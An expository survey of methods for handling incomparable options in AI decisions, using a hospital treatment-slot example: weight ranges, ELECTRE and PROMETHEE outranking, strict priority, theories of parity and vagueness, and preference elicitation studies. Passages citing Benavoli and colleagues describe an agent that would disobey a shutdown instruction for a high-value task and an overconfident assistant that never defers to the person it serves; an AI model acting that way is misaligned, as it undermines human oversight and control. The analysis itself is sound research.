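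For weighted sums of two values, two models are enough if they are at the ends of the range of weights. One model with a weight of 0.4 on benefit and one with 0.6 would together give the same partial ordering of the hospital's candidates as the whole range. Three models with weights of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 would all rank B above A, so the agent would miss the conflict.

Wang has not tested whether the proposal is technically feasible and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model. Reward models learned from data can also disagree because of training errors, and under a unanimity rule, one faulty model can make a clear case look hard. Engineers would therefore need to set the differences in weights deliberately, rather than train several models and hope that their disagreements reflect conflicts between values.

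A weight range can also help people check a system that uses only one exchange rate. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, shows how to estimate that rate from a system's decisions. Suppose that a car brakes whenever the estimated probability that an object is a pedestrian passes some threshold. If the threshold is optimal for the losses that the designers had in mind, then:

loss from needless braking ÷ loss from a missed pedestrian = (rise in detection rate ÷ rise in false-alarm rate) × (pedestrians ÷ other objects)

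The two rises are the ones that lowering the threshold slightly would cause. Suppose that the detection rate would rise by 1 percentage point and the false-alarm rate by 5, and that one object in 100 is a pedestrian. The ratio is then 0.2 × 1/99, or 1/495, so the threshold implies that missing one pedestrian is as bad as braking needlessly 495 times. In a busier city, where one object in ten is a pedestrian, the same threshold implies that a miss is only 45 times as bad as needless braking. Bontempi's example is a car trained in the Arizona desert and then driven in the centre of Naples. If the designers had agreed on an acceptable range, they could check whether each figure falls inside it. However, Bontempi tried the method only on simulated agents, and it assumes that the threshold is optimal for some pair of losses.

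### Outranking with a veto

Outranking methods have had a separate "incomparable" result for decades. Bernard Roy developed the best-known family of them, ELECTRE, after analysts in France had practical difficulties with single-score methods in the late 1960s. Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* describes the simplest version, in which X outranks Y if X passes two tests.

- **Concordance:** the values on which X is at least as good as Y carry at least a certain share of the total weight.
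- **No veto:** Y is not ahead of X by more than a veto threshold on any value.

"Outranks" here means "is at least as good as", so applying the tests in both directions gives one of the usual four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or, if neither outranks the other, they are incomparable. A value's full weight counts for whichever option is ahead on that value, however small the lead, so the weights work like votes rather than exchange rates between values.

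Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, give an example with four equally weighted values.

| Option | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Y | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

A weighted sum puts X slightly ahead, because three modest leads make up for a large deficit on value 4. Suppose instead that concordance requires a share of 0.7 and the veto threshold is 3 points. X leads on three of the four values, so its share is 0.75 and it passes the concordance test. But Y leads by 3.1 points on value 4, which triggers the veto. Y leads only on that value, so its share is 0.25 and it fails the test. Neither outranks the other, so X and Y are incomparable.

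More elaborate versions of ELECTRE also allow for imprecise scores. Figueira and colleagues treat a gap of up to 1 point as a tie and reduce a value's vote gradually as the gap grows from 1 point to 2. X leads by 1.2 points on values 1 and 2, so Y keeps 80% of the vote on each, and Y gets the full vote on values 3 and 4. Y's share is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.9, so Y now outranks X, while the veto still stops X from outranking Y. With the same scores, X is better on a weighted sum, the two are incomparable on the simple rule, and Y is better once small gaps count as ties.

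The thresholds matter a great deal, and Figueira and colleagues say that no threshold has a "true value". Bouyssou suggests setting a veto threshold by imagining an option that is better than its rival on every value except one, on which it is among the worst and the rival is among the best. If people still accept that the option is at least as good as its rival, that value needs no veto. Otherwise, the analyst narrows the gap on that value until they do accept it, then sets the threshold slightly above the remaining gap.

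Requiring a concordance share of 1 turns the rule into Pareto dominance. Lowering the share or raising the veto thresholds adds comparisons, but Bouyssou warns that the added comparisons are riskier. One risk is that they may not be transitive. Suppose that three equally weighted values rank three options as follows, and that concordance requires two of the three values.

| Value | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
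|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P |
| 3 | R | P | Q |

If P outranks Q, Q outranks R, and R outranks P, each option loses to another and none is maximal. A veto can also break transitivity without creating a cycle. With a veto threshold of 3 points, X may outrank Y despite being 2 points behind on one value, and Y may outrank Z despite being 2 points behind on the same value. But X is then 4 points behind Z on that value, so the veto stops X from outranking Z.

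An outranking relation can contain cycles, so it is not always a partial ordering. The simplest version of ELECTRE collapses each cycle into a single item. It then looks for a set of options that don't outrank one another, where every option outside the set is outranked by at least one option in it.

PROMETHEE, which Brans and Vincke introduced in *A Preference Ranking Organisation Method*, adds up the evidence for and against each candidate. In a simple version with equal weights, the evidence for a candidate is the total number of points by which it leads each of the others, counting benefit and urgency separately. The evidence against it is the total number of points by which the others lead it.

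| Candidate | Points for | Points against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| D | 2 | 16 | −14 |

PROMETHEE I ranks one candidate above another only if it has at least as many points for it and no more points against it. B has more points for it than A but also more against it, so A and B are incomparable. Both rank above C, and C ranks above D. PROMETHEE II instead ranks candidates by their points for minus their points against, which gives a total ordering with B first.

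Although PROMETHEE I is transitive, how it ranks two candidates can depend on which other candidates are included. If C withdraws, A has 8 points for and 4 against, and B has 10 for and 3 against. B now ranks above A, although neither has changed and C ranked below both. Most ELECTRE methods allow similar reversals. Figueira and colleagues defend the reversals as a sign that the comparison was never robust, and add that these methods are not meant to discover a best option that already exists. This defence is reasonable when an analyst is advising people who can look into the reversal, but much weaker for an automated system, where A would have to be told that the slot went to B because C withdrew.

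### Strict priority

A designer can avoid incomparability by ranking the values in order of priority. The system compares options on the most important value and looks at the next one only to break a tie. This is called a lexicographic ordering, after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter, then their second. If benefit has priority, the hospital's ranking is C, A, B, D. If urgency has priority, it is B, A, D, C. The rule needs no weights, and the differences between scores don't have to be meaningful.

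A drawback of strict priority is that it ignores large losses on lower-priority values. Suppose a new candidate scores 8.9 for benefit and 10 for urgency. If benefit has strict priority, C still gets the slot, because a lead of 0.1 on benefit outweighs a deficit of 9 on urgency. For the original four candidates, any weight on benefit above 0.75 gives the same ranking as strict priority. But with a weight of 0.9, the new candidate would beat C by 9.01 to 8.2. No finite weight gives the same result as strict priority for all possible scores.

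Some designers want this property. Benavoli and colleagues propose strict priority for instructions to shut down. Suppose an agent loses 1,000 points for disobeying such an instruction. An agent that maximises its total would still disobey for a task worth 1,001. If obeying has strict priority, the agent obeys however much the task is worth. Benavoli and colleagues also suggest that a developer's instructions could take priority over a user's in the same way. Ranked traffic rules for self-driving cars also use strict priority.

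Strict priority works best when the most important value has only a few levels, such as obeying or disobeying an instruction. If the value is finely graded, actions rarely tie on it, so the other values rarely affect the decision. The problem is worse with probabilities. Almost any two actions differ at least slightly in how likely they are to cause a death, so a car that gave strict priority to minimising that probability would probably never start a journey.

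Treating small gaps as ties can create a cycle. Suppose that benefit has priority, that a gap of 1 point or less counts as a tie, and that a candidate F scores 7 for benefit and 6 for urgency. A beats C and F beats A, because each pair ties on benefit and the winner scores higher on urgency. But C beats F, because C is 2 points ahead on benefit. Fixed bands, such as "low", "medium" and "high" benefit, avoid the cycle, but they can separate two candidates with almost the same score if a boundary falls between them.

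### Choosing a construction

Dominance is the safest rule to start with, because none of the other rules places a dominated option above the one that dominates it. It may be enough if there are only two or three values and people can examine the undominated options. With more values, the designer must first remove those that overlap, and then usually add some judgement about how the rest compare.

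For an automated system with a few values on reasonable numerical scales, a weight range is usually the best way to add that judgement. The resulting ordering is always transitive, the comparison of two options never depends on the others, and people can challenge the range by disputing either end. If experts can agree only that one outcome is "somewhat worse" than another, weighted totals are spuriously precise, and an outranking method may suit the problem better. Figueira and colleagues recommend ELECTRE for problems with more than five values, up to about a dozen. With an outranking method, however, the designer has to check for cycles and for rankings that reverse when options are added or removed, so it suits advice to a committee better than decisions that nobody reviews.

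Strict priority is appropriate only if no gain on a lower value could justify any loss on a higher one. Few pairs of values meet that standard over their whole range, but particular requirements may meet it. For example, a hospital could first exclude anyone for whom the treatment would be unsafe, then apply a weight range to the remaining candidates.

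## How to tell incomparability from equality, ignorance and vagueness

With weights on benefit from 0.4 to 0.6, the hospital's system leaves candidates A and B unranked, which could have several explanations. The two might have equally strong claims to the slot. One might have the stronger claim without anyone knowing which. "Stronger claim" might be too vague to settle such a close case. Or neither claim might be stronger even though they are not equal, and only this last possibility is incomparability. The explanation matters because a coin toss is sensible if the claims are equal, but not if a blood test could show who needs treatment more.

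### The small improvement test

Equality is the easiest explanation to rule out. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. The small improvement test is to make one option slightly better and check whether it is now better than the other. If it isn't, the original options were not equal.

Let A+ be a candidate just like A, but with a benefit score of 8.2 instead of 8.

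| Candidate | Total with weight 0.4 on benefit | Total with weight 0.6 on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.60 | 6.40 |
| A+ | 5.68 | 6.52 |
| B | 6.80 | 6.20 |

A+ is better than A at every weight, but B still scores higher than A+ at one end of the range and lower at the other. Since the improvement has not put A+ above B, A and B were not equal. If the hospital had used a single weight of 4/7 on benefit, A and B would have tied at 6.29, and A+ would have beaten B with 6.40.

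It helps to check how much a score would have to change to rank the pair. Raising A's urgency from 4 to 7 would put A above B across the whole range of weights, but raising its benefit from 8 even to 10 would not. Lowering A's benefit from 8 to 7.6 would put B ahead at every weight, so if A's benefit score is slightly too high, B could be the clear winner.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) traces the argument behind the test to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa in 1974. Twenty years earlier, the statistician Leonard Savage had used similar premises to tell preference from indifference in people's behaviour.

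The test rules out only equality. Suppose the correct weight is exactly 0.5, but the doctor knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. B then scores 6.5, which is better than A at 6.0 and A+ at 6.1, but the doctor can't tell that B is better and gives the same answers as someone who thinks no correct weight exists. The test is also consistent with vagueness, as Chang accepts.

### Ignorance of a ranking that exists

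Epistemicists hold that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal, even when nobody can find out which. Their best argument is against the judgement that A+ is *not* better than B. Comparing very different things is difficult, so perhaps the most anyone can rationally say is "I don't know".

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) replies with a case in which ignorance seems impossible, because the only question is which drink tastes better to someone who has just tasted them all. This person judges that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of jasmine tea tastes better than the other. A slightly more fragrant tea tastes better than the first tea but still no better than the coffee. *Hard Choices* adds a medical example, in which a patient must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches.

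An epistemicist could accept these cases and still claim that questions about careers or justice have hidden answers. Chang responds with the example of an appointments committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither shows more talent. The committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, so the epistemicist must explain why careful people would keep making the same mistake. This example is less convincing than the coffee one because a careful committee can be wrong. A patient has special authority over which pain is worse, but no doctor has that authority over whose claim to treatment is stronger.

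Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests asking whether the choice would still be difficult if we knew everything relevant to it. A system can partly answer this by calculation. Suppose A's true benefit score could be anywhere from 7 to 9. At 7, B is better across the whole weight range, while at 9, the pair is unranked. A further medical test could therefore show that B is better, and the system should recommend one if there is time. If A's score could only be between 7.8 and 8.2, no result would rank the pair, and testing would only delay treatment.

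Goodman also counts uncertainty about values as ignorance, such as not knowing whether to care more about saving children or protecting the oceans. A blood test can't resolve this kind of uncertainty, but discussion with patients and clinicians might narrow the range of weights. If a correct ranking exists but nobody can discover it, the system can only estimate which option is more likely to be better.

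### Vagueness about which option is better

In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Broome argues that apparent incomparability is really vagueness. Broome compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. The reds are definitely redder than the orange and the purples are definitely not, but some colours in between are borderline cases. Learning more about those colours would not settle whether they are redder than the orange, because "redder than" has no sharp boundary. Broome thinks "better than" is vague in the same way.

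In the theory of vagueness that Broome uses, a vague phrase has many acceptable precise meanings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. If each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives one precise meaning of "stronger claim", then "A has the stronger claim" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. But each weight either ranks the pair or makes it a tie, so "one claim is stronger or the two are equal" is definitely true. Someone who thinks A and B are incomparable says that statement is false.

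Broome argues that the unranked zone seems to have degrees. As A's benefit rises from 8 towards 10, A should get closer to being better than B. A leads B at 14% of the weights in the range when A's benefit is 8, at 22% when it is 8.2 and at 78% when it is 10. Vagueness can explain this progression. If it were definitely false throughout the zone that either candidate is better, all these versions of A would seem to have the same status.

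Broome once relied on a stronger argument, based on the collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, and it is at least borderline that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better. This would rule out incomparability alongside vagueness. Broome now accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who for a holiday prefers any large country to any that is not large, and has no further preferences about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which is possible only if France is definitely large. A similar comparison with China, which is definitely large, implies that France is definitely not large. Broome still thinks that the principle may hold in ordinary cases.

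Chang's main objection, in the same book, is that people can settle vagueness by stipulation. If an actor is borderline bald, we can decide to count him as bald, and that settles the question. But if someone stipulates that investment banking is a better career than interior design, the question of which is better stays open. High stakes don't explain the difference, because the question also stays open when a teacher arbitrarily declares one of two very different finger paintings more beautiful.

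This is a serious difficulty for Broome's view, but only if one shares Chang's intuition that the question stays open. If Broome is right, the hospital may draw a precise line and program the system to apply it to everyone, much as the law sets an exact age of adulthood. The hospital should then describe the line as a policy, not as a discovery about who deserved treatment more.

### No comparison, or a fourth kind

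Raz thinks that some pairs cannot be compared. Besides using the small improvement test, he argues that certain relationships depend on refusing to compare. Part of being a good spouse, for example, is not treating time together as something to exchange for money. Andersson and Herlitz call this "constitutive incomparability". The argument works well for marriage, but it gives less support for incomparability between two patients, because a hospital has to compare them.

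The main objection to incomparability is that it is hard to see how anyone could choose between incomparable options for a reason. Raz answers that wanting a pear can justify choosing it over a banana, even if the two are incomparable and the want played no part in comparing them. Chang replies that if the want is relevant, it should have counted in the comparison, and if it isn't, using it changes the question. Her reply also applies to a hospital that chooses between A and B by waiting time. The system should report that waiting time decided the case and that benefit and urgency did not.

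Chang thinks that many of these pairs are comparable after all, by a fourth relation called parity. The "chaining argument" for parity starts by supposing that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. A very bad sculptor, Talentlessi, is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. A long series of imagined sculptors connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly different from the last in one respect. Chang claims that such a slight difference can't make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart must then be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, they must stand in a fourth relation.

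*Hard Choices* describes parity as a difference in value that has a size but no direction, so it favours neither option. Equally good options do not differ in value.

The weak point of the chaining argument is its claim about slight changes. This resembles the claim that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, which seems true at each step but can't be true of all of them. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument goes wrong in the same way, by relying on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang replies that the phrase may not be vague, since comparability doesn't seem to come in degrees, but grants that this may not be decisive.

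Chang also concedes that the claim fails when a rule such as Pareto dominance generates the comparisons. If two people's well-being is 10 and 9 in one situation and 9 and 10 in another, neither situation dominates. If the 9 in the second rises to 10, the second dominates the first. A weight range has similar boundaries, since A is worse than B if A's benefit score is 7.6 but the two are unranked if it is 7.7. The hospital's calculations therefore can't show whether A and B are on a par or cannot be compared.

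In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang also argues that parity is incompatible with representing each option's value as an interval. Even engineers with no interest in parity should be careful with intervals. A's totals run from 5.60 to 6.40 and A+'s from 5.68 to 6.52, so a system that checked only for overlap would leave the two unranked, although A+ is better at every weight.

Chang allows a coin toss between options that are equally good, but not between options that are on a par. A person facing parity can commit to one of the values at stake and so gain a new reason to choose. Chang extends this idea to a proposal for AI design. A machine should therefore not randomise between options on a par when someone responsible is available to make that commitment.

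### Several permissible rankings

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, explain incomparability in terms of what people may reasonably prefer. One option is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and two are equally good if everyone ought to be indifferent between them. They are incomparable if people may rank them in different ways. An advantage of this account is that it traces incomparability to the different weights that reasonable people can, within limits, give to benefit and urgency.

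It also accounts for degrees of comparability, which Broome offered as evidence for vagueness. Hájek and Rabinowicz find it hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, but progressively easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, Schumann and Salieri. They measure how close one option is to being better than another by the share of permissible rankings that favour it. If every weight counts equally, 22% of the rankings favour A+ over B and 14% favour A over B, so A+ is closer than A to being better than B.

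These percentages can't justify the value judgements that the model is supposed to represent. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some rankings to count for more than others, and they choose the weights to fit those judgements. Someone also has to decide which rankings are permissible, and the boundary between permissible and impermissible rankings may itself be vague.

Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that supporters of vagueness can use the same model by treating each ranking as a precise meaning of "better" instead of a permissible preference. No output of the model can show which interpretation is right, but the interpretation affects what the hospital may claim. If the rankings are permissible preferences, the hospital can defend its choice as reasonable but has to admit that another hospital could reasonably choose differently.

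The system should also keep to the ranking it has adopted. Suppose it picks A over B on Monday and an identical B over A+ on Tuesday. Each choice is permissible by itself, but the first requires a weight above 0.571 and the second a weight below 0.556, so no single ranking supports both. Broome objects that Rabinowicz does not satisfactorily explain why people should not combine preferences in this way. But a public hospital has a reason to avoid doing so, because it should treat like cases alike.

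Eckersley's formalism describes the fourth answer as uncertainty, which blurs the distinction between ignorance and incomparability. If 14% were the probability that A is better, B would be the sensible choice, and better evidence should move the figure towards 0 or 100%. If 14% is only a share of the acceptable weights, B is not "probably better", and better evidence about the patients may not change the figure. Wang separates ignorance from incomparability with a thought experiment in which all ethics experts are certain, and agree, that no exact set of weights is correct. No uncertainty or disagreement remains, but some options are still incomparable.

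### The Identification Problem

In the 2026 revision of *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang argues that current AI agents cannot tell when options are incomparable. Wang calls this the Identification Problem and distinguishes it from the Resolution Problem, which is how to settle a hard choice once a system has found one.

Pareto methods don't pick out incomparable pairs, because the set of undominated options can also contain pairs that are ranked or tied. A, B and C are all undominated, but the weight range leaves only A and B unranked. To illustrate ties, Wang imagines one consumer who is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and another who finds the same bundles incomparable. Both would agree that neither bundle dominates.

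A weighted sum cannot represent incomparability, because it always returns a ranking or a tie. According to Wang, training a language model on several goals or on a list of written principles has the same limitation, because developers settle the trade-offs during training, when they build a single measure of reward.

Entropy can show how undecided a system seems, but it can't identify the cause. It measures how evenly the system spreads probability over its possible outputs. For two options, it is highest at 50/50, where it equals 1 bit, and falls to about 0.47 bits at 90/10. A system might be at 50/50 because the options are equal, because it lacks an important fact or because the values conflict, and the entropy is 1 bit in all three cases.

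Suppose a system picks A+, a slightly improved version of A, over A 95% of the time. If its choices depended on one noisy score per option, and A and B had equal scores, it would also pick A+ over B 95% of the time. If it picks A+ over B only half the time, equality doesn't explain the result. Incomparability might not explain it either, because the system could be less reliable when it compares very different options. Supplying missing facts and repeating the comparison would help check for ignorance.

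Wang's claim that all current AI agents have the problem is too sweeping if it includes systems built on outranking or a weight range, which can leave a pair unranked. But those systems can't show why a pair is unranked, because an inaccurate benefit score can produce the same answer as a real conflict between values.

The problem also affects AI training data. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, they may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily or formed a preference only after long thought. Wang points out that the recorded choice is the same in each case, so a model trained on it could learn a preference the person never had.

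### Do language models make choices?

A language model can easily reply that a choice is hard, but Wang argues that it only imitates someone choosing, by predicting one piece of text after another. It has no wish to save money or eat good seafood in Lisbon. Wang extends this argument to language-model agents that can act directly, because their underlying structure is the same.

This argument is weak because "predicting text" describes only a model's output, and the process that produces it could include weighing one consideration against another. A decision-maker also doesn't need a personal stake in the result. A travel agent can choose a hotel for a client without wanting to stay there, and Wang treats self-driving cars as a clear case of AI decision-making even though they have no wish for a comfortable ride. Wang is more convincing in saying that it is hard to show that a model's internal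 processes amount to weighing anything, but research could supply the missing evidence.

Stable trade-offs would count against Wang's claim. If a model only plays a part, the rate at which it trades benefit against urgency should change with the part. Researchers could vary the wording, the order of the options and the character the model is told to play, then check whether the same rate also predicts what an agent does when its actions have real effects. Evidence from inside the model would be stronger. If researchers found separate internal representations of benefit and urgency, they could strengthen one and check whether the choice shifted as a trade-off would predict. If the choice instead flipped whenever they swapped the candidates' names, that would support Wang.

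Wang argues that even if models do make choices, no study has shown that they can recognise incomparable options. The studies Wang reviews either assume a complete ranking or look for conflicts between principles, which are not enough to make options incomparable. A better experiment would include exact ties, pairs with a missing fact and pairs whose values conflict. The model would predict whether a small improvement to one option or a new fact would settle each choice, and researchers would check those predictions against its later choices.

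Wang doubts that behaviour alone can identify incomparability, because the concept depends on reflection about values. This doubt is justified, but it applies equally to people. A doctor's answers can show that A and B are not equal, but an epistemicist can always attribute those answers to the doctor's ignorance.

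## How to ask for comparisons without forcing an answer

A weight range has to come from people's judgements. Surveys usually collect these by asking which of two options is better, and most accept only those two answers. A doctor who thinks that neither patient A nor patient B has the stronger claim to the hospital's treatment slot still has to pick one, and the survey records only that choice.

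### What a forced choice does to the data

Developers usually analyse such answers with a Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option X a single score *u*(X) and assumes that the chance of picking X over Y depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(X over Y) = 1/(1 + e^(*u*(Y) − *u*(X)))

With equal scores, the chance of picking either option is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the chance of picking the higher-scoring option to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. On this model, people usually pick the option with the higher score but sometimes make mistakes. The model also assumes that their preferences are complete, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. If someone is torn and picks each option half the time, the model can only represent this as two equal scores.

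This conclusion causes problems when there is a third option. Suppose a doctor answers like the system described earlier, picking A+ over A 95% of the time and A+ over B half the time, and also picks A over B half the time. If the survey asks about each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put B halfway between A and A+.

| Choice | How often the doctor makes it | How often the fitted model predicts it |
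|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The fitted model ranks B against both of the others, although the doctor did not, and it understates the doctor's one clear preference. Asking the same questions more often would not correct either error.

### Why a torn person looks unreliable

Benavoli and colleagues describe one way in which random-looking answers could arise. Suppose that a person cares about two values and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight *w* on the first. The person aims for the same weight *t* each time, but the weight actually used varies a little from question to question, with a standard deviation of τ. If X leads Y by *d*₁ on the first value and *d*₂ on the second (negative if X is behind), the person picks X whenever *wd*₁ + (1 − *w*)*d*₂ is above zero. For small variations in the weight, this gives:

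P(X over Y) ≈ Φ( [*td*₁ + (1 − *t*)*d*₂] / [τ × |*d*₁ − *d*₂|] )

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is X's lead at the intended weight, and the denominator is how much that lead varies.

For example, suppose a doctor aims for a weight of 0.55 on benefit, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A leads B by 3 points on benefit and trails by 4 on urgency. At the intended weight, A is behind by 0.15, and the standard deviation of the gap is 0.35, so the doctor picks A about 33% of the time. Now compare B with a candidate who scores 0.15 lower on both values. The overall gap is still 0.15, but the doctor always picks B because no weight can reverse the result. Answers are noisier when the values conflict, even if the totals are no closer than in an easy case. A standard Bradley-Terry model can't capture this pattern because it assumes equal noise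 for every pair.

Benavoli and colleagues then ask how an AI assistant should treat someone who answers like this. The assistant can act immediately, do nothing or defer to the person. Suppose it is certain about the doctor's intended weight and is about to give the slot to B. If it defers, there is a one-in-three chance that the doctor picks A and loses 0.15 points of value, so the assistant expects to do better by acting alone. They prove that, in general, deferring is never the assistant's best action if the person's answers look noisy and the assistant has no uncertainty about that person's utility function. In 1,000 simulated games, an assistant that learned from 30 noisy comparisons and kept only its best estimate never deferred.

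If the person is allowed to answer "incomparable", the assistant can learn a separate utility for each value and compare its own actions by dominance. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, even if the assistant is certain about the utilities. This guarantee is modest, because acting alone may not be dominated either. The guarantee fails if the person also makes ordinary mistakes and the assistant is certain about the utilities.

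The argument assumes an overconfident assistant as well as a forced choice. An assistant that stays uncertain about what the person values may still defer to them, even after learning from forced answers. The theorems of Benavoli and colleagues support the claim that forced choices make rational people look error-prone, which is dangerous if the system learning from those choices is overconfident. That is narrower than their claim that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start" because it forces these choices.

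### Conflict and indifference

A person may be unable to choose between two options because the difference between them hardly matters or because there are strong reasons for each. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models these two states separately. Most people are indifferent if a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but they may be in conflict if it will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers. In both cases, the difference in strength between the arguments for each side may be close to zero, and a Bradley-Terry model keeps only that difference.

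Flanigan and Si multiply each option's lead on a value by that value's weight, then add up the weighted leads separately for each option.

- **Indifference:** the two sums together fall below a threshold.
- **Conflict:** the two sums together reach that threshold, but the gap between them is less than a set share of their total.

In every other case, the person has a clear preference. With equal weights and scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, A's lead on benefit counts for 0.15 and B's lead on urgency for 0.20. These leads add up to 0.35 and differ by 0.05, which is 14% of their sum. If both thresholds are 0.25, the pair is in conflict.

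For two equally weighted values, this conflict rule is equivalent to a weight range. At a threshold of 0.25, one option is clearly better only if the evidence for it is at least five-thirds of the evidence against it. This is the same as requiring that option to be at least as good as the other at every weight from 0.375 to 0.625.

The indifference rule works less well for building an ordering. Suppose X leads Y by 4 points on benefit and trails by 2 on urgency, while Y trails Z by 2 on benefit and leads by 4 on urgency. With the same thresholds, X is clearly better than Y, and Y is clearly better than Z. But X leads Z by only 2 points on each value, so the model classes X and Z as indifferent, even though X dominates Z. A designer can use the model to learn weights from people's answers, but should then compute the ordering separately.

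### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure the damage from forced choices. Each decision involved five candidates with five features, and the researchers drew 40 sets of true weights at random. For each set, a learning algorithm chose pairs of candidates for a simulated person to compare, selecting pairs that would narrow down the weights quickly. The person answered clear questions according to a Bradley-Terry model, but followed one of three habits when undecided. Both thresholds were 0.25.

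| Habit when undecided | Effect on the learned weights | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | No consistent direction | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important feature that clearly separates the two | Too much weight on the top feature in 38 of 40 runs | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate more like oneself | Tilt towards the person's own features in 35 of 40 runs | 2.6% | 39% |

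The losses measure the value lost when the learned rule picks the wrong candidate. The average loss is expressed as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss as a share of the largest possible gap.

Across the three habits, the error in the weights was 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. It was negligible when the person answered every question as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The average loss is much smaller because slightly wrong weights usually still pick a good candidate, so a hospital that wants only good decisions on average might accept forced answers. But forced answers are a poor basis for publishing weights as a statement of what its doctors value, and the worst-case losses would matter a great deal to the patients affected.

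### What an undecided answer adds

The simplest alternative is to let people skip hard questions and ignore the skipped ones. Flanigan and Si found that this works badly. The table below gives their results with both thresholds at 0.4. The largest possible weight error is 2.

| Treatment of undecided cases | Weight error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly | 0.16 | 1.2% |
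| Undecided answers discarded | 0.34 | 1.8% |
| Undecided answers used | 0.014 | 0.03% |

The learner that used undecided answers brought the weight error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, a realistic number for a survey. It did almost as well when a single "undecided" answer covered both conflict and indifference. It could also learn the two thresholds along with the weights.

The hospital example shows why undecided answers are informative. A forced choice between A and B reveals only whether the doctor's weight on benefit is above or below 4/7, and only if the doctor makes no mistakes. With a conflict threshold of 0.25, the same question has three possible answers. "B" means the weight is below 0.44, "A" means it is above 0.69, and "undecided" means it is in between. Discarding the undecided answers leaves the learner with an unrepresentative set of easy cases.

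These results depend on simulated people who accurately report whether they are undecided. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the undecided answer to save effort, and that the gains could shrink if the survey asked random questions. When the thresholds were so high that the person was undecided about most pairs, the learner learned more from idealized forced answers than from answers that included "undecided".

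Pairwise comparisons can't reveal some values, whatever answers the survey allows. Suppose a person strongly wants two kidneys to go to different patients and has a slight preference for a relative. A question about one kidney can't reveal the first wish, because the fair answer depends on who gets the other. Only the slight family preference affects the answers, so an algorithm that learns from them would give the relative both kidneys. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state such priorities directly, then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons.

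### What people do when they may decline to choose

The simulations assume that people are often undecided and will say so. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) with 15 hypothetical choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. Each patient was described by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to "flip a coin".

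| Group | Answers for the more popular patient | Answers for the less popular patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to pick | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

If people flipped the coin only when they had no leaning either way, splitting the flips equally between the patients should reproduce the first group's results. An equal split gives the less popular patient 23%, which is higher than the first group's share, while discarding the flips gives 11%, which is lower. McElfresh and colleagues statistically reject both ways of handling the flips. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the figures imply that people who would have flipped a coin favoured the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to pick.

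Many of these people therefore leaned towards one patient but still preferred not to choose. McElfresh and colleagues list several possible reasons from earlier research. The patients may seem too similar, both may seem very deserving or undeserving, or each may be better in some way. People may also not want to "play god" and prefer to leave the responsibility to someone or something else. Only the case where each patient is better in some way resembles incomparability, and a coin flip doesn't show which reason applied.

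Repeating a question gives another kind of evidence. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. They did this in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices and included the same six pairs, three easy and three controversial. The researchers changed the order of the patients and features to make the repeats harder to notice.

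On average, people gave something other than their usual answer to the controversial pairs 10% to 18% of the time. In the second study, they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for the controversial ones. Accidental choices don't explain the difference, because people in that study had to confirm every choice and changed fewer than 2% of them.

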